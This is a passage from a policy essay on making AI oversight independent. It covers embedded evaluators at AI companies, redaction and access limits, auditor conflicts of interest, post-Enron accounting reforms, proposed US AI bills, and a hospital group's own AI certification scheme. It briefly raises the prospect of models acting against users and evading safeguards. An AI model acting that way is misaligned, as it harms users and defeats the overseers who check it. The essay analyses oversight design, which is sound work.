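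Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Both can be true. The more Anthropic removes, the closer its power to redact comes to a veto, because a published conclusion is worth little without its evidence.

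Apollo Research has negotiated sensible protections against the misuse of redactions. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the limits of its own work "meta-transparency".

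Another, more worrying term bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it some other way. If an engineer mentioned over lunch that a monitor was off for a week in October, for example, Apollo couldn't publish that on the engineer's word alone. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, and Apollo can at least report a refusal to confirm something. But conversations with staff are one of the main reasons to put evaluators inside a company, and in the Boeing and Robodebt affairs, employees knew what had gone wrong.

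NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he thinks the four assessors are good choices and is glad the pilot is happening at all. He also thinks OpenAI may well be right that the pilot satisfies the White House accord. If so, the accord requires less than Altman had offered 17 days before it was signed.

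By December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that the evaluators might be unable to tell whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Apollo's willingness to embarrass OpenAI in public a few weeks into the pilot is a good sign, but the arrangement is worrying because Apollo could do nothing except complain.

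OpenAI has some reason to be careful, because evaluators who see its secrets are also a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. This risk easily justifies limits on copying files or taking laptops home, but it is much harder to justify limits on which questions the evaluators may investigate.

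*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers usually give software companies the same time. The arrangement works well with a firm deadline, because otherwise a company can delay publication by fixing problems slowly.

### Money and friendship

Anthropic's other embedded evaluator is Accenture, the consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which will include attacking new models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards.

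*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Because Accenture is a customer, its assessment is closer to a second-party one. Accenture also helps other companies adopt AI, and a report that Claude was unsafe could hurt that business.

Accenture takes in about $70 billion a year, so it could easily survive losing Anthropic as a client. The people in charge of the Anthropic project may feel they have more to lose, as did the partners at large accounting firms whose careers depended on one client.

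Anthropic admits the problem. It is paying Accenture directly but thinks the money should come from a shared pool or from government, and neither source of funding exists yet. That is a fair excuse for the first year. But the accord's six signatories already plan to meet regularly about standards, and they could set up a pool themselves without waiting for Congress. If each paid $50 million a year into a fund run by someone else, it would have $300 million a year to spend on auditors, and no company could reward a lenient one.

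Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor still has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might one day buy it.

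METR has traditionally been funded by donations instead of fees from the companies it evaluates, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Financial dependence is therefore less of a concern, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR still isn't independent of Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

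Gyges also objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside banks. A bank can't ask its supervisors to leave, but Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

The point about authority is correct, and good character at METR would not change that. The point about friendship is harder to judge. METR has published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems, which is some evidence that it is independent in fact, though it is less independent in appearance. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them know each other, so a rule as strict as the one for accountants might disqualify most of the people who could do the job. METR could still keep staff with close friends at Anthropic off its Anthropic team. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since it would have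 been easier for Anthropic to let no outsiders in.

### What changed after Enron

Accountants have been through this before. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other services, so Andersen stood to lose more than the audit fee if it upset its client. After both firms collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed the rules for companies listed in the United States:

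- A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor, so the managers no longer do.
- The auditor can't sell the client most kinds of consulting, such as designing its accounting systems.
- The partner in charge of the audit has to hand over to someone else after five years.
- A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year.
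- A new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, sets auditing standards, inspects a sample of audits, and can fine auditors or ban them.

Congress still lets companies pay their own auditors, but it tried to offset the conflict of interest by taking the choice of auditor away from managers and having auditors inspected. In the incentive model used earlier, the ban on consulting reduces b, the auditor's gain from approving accounts that should fail. Inspections raise q, the chance of getting caught, and the power to ban auditors raises L, the auditor's loss if caught.

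The board's inspectors found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Those figures overstate the problem, because inspectors deliberately pick many risky audits, and a poor audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. But two decades after Enron, auditors with clear standards and a regulator watching them still often do inadequate work, and hardly anyone would know this without the inspections.

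Auditors have also tried to cheat the inspectors. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, with help from former board employees. Inspections do little good if auditors know in advance which audits will be inspected. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

The White House accord copies only part of this system. It includes a board committee that will oversee the external auditor, but it doesn't give that committee the sole power to hire one. It also has no ban on consulting, no cooling-off period and nobody to inspect the auditors. OpenAI has written some rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for its own assessors. These are better than none, but the company under assessment shouldn't write them.

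Accenture's independence would be very doubtful under the American rules for accountants. Those rules allow an accounting firm to buy a client's products as an ordinary customer, but forbid a close business partnership with the client.

An inspector of AI auditors would be the most useful thing to copy, and it could start before standards are perfect. It could pick one in ten audits, ask another team to repeat the main tests on a saved version of the model, and publish how often the two teams' results disagreed. When METR moved into Anthropic, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access.

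### Would government evaluators be better?

A government evaluator doesn't depend on a company for its fee, and a law could give it access that no company could withdraw. The United States has taken some rather improvised steps towards this. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but expressly ruled out licensing. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it didn't let them return until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

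No private auditor could have done that to Anthropic. But METR publishes its reviews, while The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. A company therefore can't be sure what tests its model has to pass. The public can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they had a quarrel with the company, or whether they approved another as a favour.

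The government also has its own interests. It is a large customer of AI companies. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, four of the six companies that later signed the accord. The government also promotes American AI abroad and has told its own agencies to adopt AI faster. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on the December deadlines, and an intelligence agency might want to use a model that a safety evaluator would consider dangerously good at hacking.

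Members of Congress want to put government testing on a legal footing. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals as of December 4, none of which is law. Each would let the government evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones:

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
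| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others |

All three would place the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business. This creates a conflict of interest like that of the old Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. But Commerce has the government's main expertise in testing AI, which is a practical reason to start there. The sponsors could reduce the conflict by giving the regulator its own budget and its own head, whom the commerce secretary couldn't dismiss.

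The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's comparison with banks, because its evaluators would be public officials whom a company couldn't dismiss. But bank supervision shows that this isn't enough to keep evaluators independent. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. In 2009 he reported that they had been too deferential to the banks, and that some who worked on site had come to see things as the banks did. This happened through years of working in the same building and relying on the bank's staff for information, even though the banks weren't paying them.

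Regular rotation would help with that, and so would a second team at headquarters that never meets the company's employees. Both need a lot of evaluators, and the government would be competing for them with companies that pay far more. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures also wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it quickly, auditors the companies choose would do most of the outside checking until well into 2028.

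## Which separations make oversight credible?

The banks didn't pay the Federal Reserve's on-site supervisors and couldn't dismiss them, but the supervisors still deferred to the banks. An auditor hired by an AI company faces a different problem, because the company can hire another firm next year. People call both arrangements "independent", so an outsider can't learn much from the word. Metzger (2011), in *Designing Agency Independence*, points out that the right structure for an independent agency depends on what it is supposed to be independent from.

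Independence is easier to assess as eight smaller questions. An outsider can usually answer them from a statute, a contract or an organisation chart, without judging anyone's character.

### Appointment and pay

Oversight is more credible when the operator can neither appoint nor remove the overseer, since it could otherwise pick a lenient one or fire a strict one. But an institution can also get rid of an overseer without firing them, by letting a one-year term lapse or abolishing the post in a reorganisation. A government can leave a board without members, as happened to the American privacy board that should have examined Mobile Fortify.

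Congress has also lost its main way of protecting federal overseers. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, because keeping her didn't fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court upheld the firing by six votes to three and overturned a 91-year-old precedent.

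Congress could give a new AI regulator its own budget, but it probably couldn't stop a president from firing the regulator's head. The regulator would then answer to the same person as the agencies whose AI it checks. The Government Accountability Office avoids this problem because it works for Congress.

If someone other than the operator pays the overseer, the operator can't use the fee to reward leniency, though it may still offer a consulting contract or a future job. Even fees fixed by law can reward leniency if the operator can choose between overseers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, two American banking regulators relied on fees from the banks they supervised, and a bank could switch regulators fairly easily. Critics say the two competed for banks by shielding them from state consumer protection laws. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms for AI audits so that companies can't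 shop around for a favourable auditor.

### Choosing and seeing the evidence

An overseer who can't choose what to examine will mostly see what the operator wants to show. One test is whether the overseer has ever asked for a system, a log or a date that the operator hadn't offered. Operators get around the overseer's power to choose mainly through definitions. The Department of Homeland Security kept 46 uses of AI outside its safeguards by deciding that they weren't high-impact after all.

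Who controls access to the data and the model can matter more than who designs the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 projects that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions. It distinguished authority over a test's design from authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access the test needs. Evaluators who had authority over the design but not over these resources never achieved more than partial independence.

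The division of labour was similar when government AI safety institutes tested AI agents together in 2025. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise and the main testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. The published reports don't establish whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone.

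Twelve projects is a small sample, and the researchers judged them from public documents. Still, the finding fits Apollo Research's complaint that OpenAI narrowed Apollo's access after the work began. Adan and colleagues also treat a research grant as safer than free credits from an AI company, because the company can withdraw the credits. An overseer who expects to need a company's access again has a reason to soften its criticism.

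### Acting on a finding

An overseer needs the power to stop the system, because without it the overseer can be right and still change nothing. Operators weaken this power with exceptions, such as waivers, pilots and "urgent business needs". The power can also be too drastic to use. An overseer who can only switch off a hospital's entire records system will tolerate many small faults. The power to suspend one feature, or to suspend a system for a few days while someone senior decides, is more useful.

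An operator finds it harder to suppress findings that the overseer can publish. It can still remove evidence, delay the report or keep it in draft indefinitely, as the Australian government did with legal advice on Robodebt. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. A fixed publication date would help, because the company couldn't then delay the report by disputing its contents.

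### Checking the overseer

Back-checks, in which a second assessor repeats a sample of the overseer's checks, catch an overseer who is careless, biased or dishonest. They were among the reforms that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful. They fail if the overseer knows in advance which cases will be rechecked, which is why KPMG's staff wanted the inspectors' list of audits to review. Even when everyone is honest, a second assessor who uses the same test as the first will miss whatever that test misses.

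Some faults appear only after a system has been used on thousands of people, and the people it harms may notice them before any expert does. But they can't complain about a system they don't know exists. An institution can also settle each complaint separately without changing the system, as the Robodebt departments did with tribunal rulings. A good complaints body therefore counts similar cases and publishes the totals.

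### Five arrangements compared

The table applies the eight questions to five overseers described earlier. "Yes" means the overseer has the power or protection and the operator can't easily take it away. "Partly" means a rule or agreement limits the operator but leaves it considerable influence. The company safety panel is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and the hired auditor has only the minimum terms in the White House accord.

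| Question | US agency's own reviewer | DPO | EDPS | Company safety panel | Hired auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone other than the operator appoint and remove the overseer? | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Does someone other than the operator pay? | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Can the overseer choose what to examine? | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Does the overseer have secure access to the evidence? | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
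| Can the overseer stop the system? | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Can the overseer publish? | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Does someone else routinely repeat a sample of the checks? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Does the overseer hear outsiders' complaints? | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |

Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because the powers depend on one another. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration could have refused to approve the 737 MAX, but it knew too little about the plane's new software to use that power well.

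The hired auditor has weaker protections than the data protection officer (DPO), even though the auditor works for a separate firm and the DPO is an employee. The law protects the DPO, while the auditor has only the protections the company agrees to. An auditor can negotiate better terms, as METR did with Anthropic.

The answer is "no" on every line for the US agency's reviewer. A conscientious reviewer may still find a serious fault, but the arrangement relies almost entirely on the reviewer's courage and the manager's goodwill.

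The EDPS comes out best. It supervises Parliament and the Council, which appoint its head and control its budget, but only the EU's Court of Justice can dismiss the head. Its complaints procedure for AI was still only a plan in March 2026. These answers assume that it is supervising somebody else's AI, and several would be worse for its own AI or for a system it has certified.

None of the five has routine back-checks. This is probably the easiest gap to close, because no one would have to give up control of the system.

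### Should one agency do both jobs?

Legal scholars disagree about how much splitting an agency can achieve. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that an agency with several goals will neglect those that are hard to measure and conflict with goals that are easier to measure. The US Forest Service could measure timber production more easily than wildlife health, and it favoured timber for decades.

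Giving each goal its own agency removes the conflict within any one agency, but Biber thinks this remedy has limited use because many goals can't be separated. If different agencies ran logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land, somebody would have to coordinate them and would face the original conflict.

The same is true of many decisions about AI. Suppose a hospital's software warns nurses when a patient may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A more sensitive setting catches more cases but produces more false alarms, and nurses learn to ignore the warnings. A safety office and an efficiency office can't each choose their own setting, so someone has to weigh both goals.

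Another option is to leave the decision with one agency and have a second agency check it. If the second agency can only comment, the first can ignore it. A legal veto is stronger, but Biber notes that federal agencies rarely sue each other and that presidents seldom want to settle their disputes.

Biber finds that a veto works best when private citizens can enforce it. Under the Endangered Species Act, the US Fish and Wildlife Service judges whether another agency's project threatens a protected species. If the agency ignores a negative verdict, anyone can ask a court to stop the project. In 1978 the Supreme Court halted a nearly finished dam in Tennessee that had cost more than $110 million, although Congress later exempted it. After lawsuits over the spotted owl in the Pacific Northwest, the Forest Service cut logging sharply and spent more on wildlife research.

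Such dramatic results are rare. A 1992 study counted more than 73,000 consultations under the act over five years. About 130 led to a finding that a project might threaten a species' survival, and 18 ended a project. Agencies may have changed harmful plans before consultations reached that point. But Biber also cites critics who think the service plays down harm to avoid conflict.

The White House budget office's memo on federal AI gives the public no power to sue. Adding that power would make agencies take their own assessments more seriously, but it would also cause delays and some weak lawsuits.

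Rachel Barkow, a law professor, argued in 2010 that scholars paid too much attention to whether a president could fire an agency's head. She was writing about agencies that protect the general public against a powerful industry, and she thought other protections could matter as much, such as secure funding, limits on taking jobs in the industry, and letting state attorneys general enforce the same law. Her argument has become more useful since the Supreme Court's ruling, because these protections don't depend on limiting the president's power to fire people.

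In *Agency Hygiene*, Bagley (2010) replied that such reforms may be politically impossible at an agency that an industry already controls. He proposed a body inside the executive branch to investigate and document such capture. More provocatively, he suggested that the government might have to carry out the body's recommendations unless Congress formally objected. This would allow reform when Congress is too busy or divided to act, but it would help less when the president likes the agency the way it is.

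### When is functional separation enough?

Since 1946, the Administrative Procedure Act has required American agencies to keep investigators and prosecutors apart from the people who decide cases. At a formal hearing, investigators and prosecutors may take part only in the open, as witnesses or lawyers. The presiding official can't work under the investigators or privately ask anyone about a disputed fact.

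However, the act exempts applications for a first licence. Approving a new AI system is much more like granting a first licence than punishing a doctor, so even this well-established rule would give little protection if Congress extended it unchanged to AI approvals.

The rule also works partly because the accused person's lawyer can object to bad evidence. An AI approval usually has no such opponent, so an institution that relies on functional separation should appoint someone to write the best case against approval, and that paper should go to the decision-maker unedited. This person won't be as motivated as a real opponent, but the decision-maker will at least have to answer an argument.

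Functional separation is probably enough when a wrong approval does limited harm, people notice it quickly and the institution can undo it. A university that uses AI to suggest library books doesn't need an outside regulator, because students will ignore bad suggestions.

Separating overseers from operators within one institution is much less convincing when its head has promised a launch date, because both groups work for that person. The separation is also too weak when victims can't tell what happened to them, or when a mistake is irreversible. In those cases someone outside the institution should have the power to stop the system, even if insiders do most of the testing.

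### What separation costs

Separate overseers lack some of the insiders' knowledge, and the best specialists may prefer to work where the systems are. An institution can reduce this problem by letting insiders run the tests and giving outsiders the raw results and the final decision. Specialists can also move between the two sides. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, which is sensible, but a long one would keep scarce experts out of work they do well.

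Separation also slows decisions. Biber describes the case of the Port of Oakland in California, which needed to dredge San Francisco Bay to expand. Several agencies could each block the work, and each cared mainly about its own goal. After years of reviews and lawsuits, they still hadn't settled whether and how the port could dredge.

Slow review can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. If a sepsis alarm would save two patients a month, three extra months of review would mean six preventable deaths. A review deadline helps, as does a limited, closely supervised trial in the meantime. But a reviewer forced to approve everything by a short deadline provides little protection, so the deadline should be longer for a system that could do serious harm.

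Having more overseers can leave nobody feeling responsible. After an accident, the operator can point to its certificate, and the certifier can point to the operator's incomplete documents. The usual answer is to keep the operator legally responsible even when it is certified. That works reasonably well for companies that can pay damages, but less well for a government department that is hard to sue.

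An outside body may also lack the resources to do its job. In its plan for supervising AI, the EDPS warns that it must cover hundreds of systems and will need enough staff, equipment and money. An under-resourced overseer can do more harm than none, because the public may trust a certificate that nobody had time to check. An overseer in this position should at least publish how many systems it examined and how many it skipped.

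An industry can capture an outside body too. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Someone could capture that body as well, along with any further body set up to watch it. It is more practical to publish enough evidence for a rival, a journalist or a court to find mistakes.

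### A hospital group that certifies its own AI

Suppose a group of 20 hospitals uses AI to read scans, warn of sepsis and decide which patients to call first. Some of these tools need approval as medical devices. A hospital also needs the group's own certificate before it can use a tool, because software that works well at one hospital can fail with another's patients or equipment. The group has issued 400 certificates and can't afford a separate regulator.

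The hospital group can start with a small safety office that has no part in buying or building AI. Board members who don't run the hospitals appoint its head and fix its budget for three years. The technology director, who wants the AI tools used, has no say in the head's pay.

The office keeps a list of every AI tool, including those that vendors have built into other products, and decides which ones need a certificate. Purchase contracts give the office access to logs and the right to test each new version. A certificate expires when the vendor changes the tool substantially or the hospital starts using it on a different group of patients.

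The head of the office can suspend a tool for 72 hours, after which the board must lift or extend the suspension in writing. Each hospital needs a backup plan, since switching off a sepsis alarm is dangerous if nurses rely on it. The office publishes its test results within 30 days, leaving out patients' data. Patients and staff can complain to an ombudsman outside the group, who sees all the complaints about a tool together.

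The group can trade back-checks with other hospital groups. If two groups check each other, each has a reason to go easy on the other. Three groups can avoid this by working in a circle, where the first checks the second, the second checks the third, and the third checks the first. A local university draws the sample at random and publishes the results, so none of the groups can hide a bad result.

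The partner could recheck 22 randomly chosen certificates a year. If 10% of all certificates are wrong, the chance that all 22 are sound is 0.9^22, or about 10%. So the partner would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one wrong certificate.

Rarer errors are much harder to find:

| Share of certificates that are wrong | Chance that 22 checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 − 0.9^22 = about 90% |
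| 2% | 1 − 0.98^22 = about 36% |

At an error rate of 2%, the partner would need about 114 checks to reach 90%. If each check takes five working days, 22 checks take 110 days, about half of one person's working year, and 114 take 570 days.

These figures are correct only if the partner picks certificates at random and always recognises a wrong one. If it recognises only half of the wrong ones, the 90% chance falls to about 68%. The formula is also meant for a very large pool of certificates, so the true chances with 400 are slightly higher.

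Rechecking 22 certificates is a fairly good way to find out whether the whole process is bad, but a poor way to deter a single dishonest approval, because each certificate has only a 5.5% chance of being rechecked. In the earlier incentive model, with a gain of 2 and a loss of 10, a false approval is worth the risk if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. The partner should therefore also recheck 10 certificates chosen at random from the 40 riskiest. This gives each of those 40 a 25% chance of being rechecked and adds 50 working days.

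The board remains the weak point because it appoints the safety office but also benefits if AI lets the hospitals treat more patients with fewer staff. The group should need the partner's written agreement before using a tool on any patient if the tool acts without a doctor or nurse reviewing its decisions.
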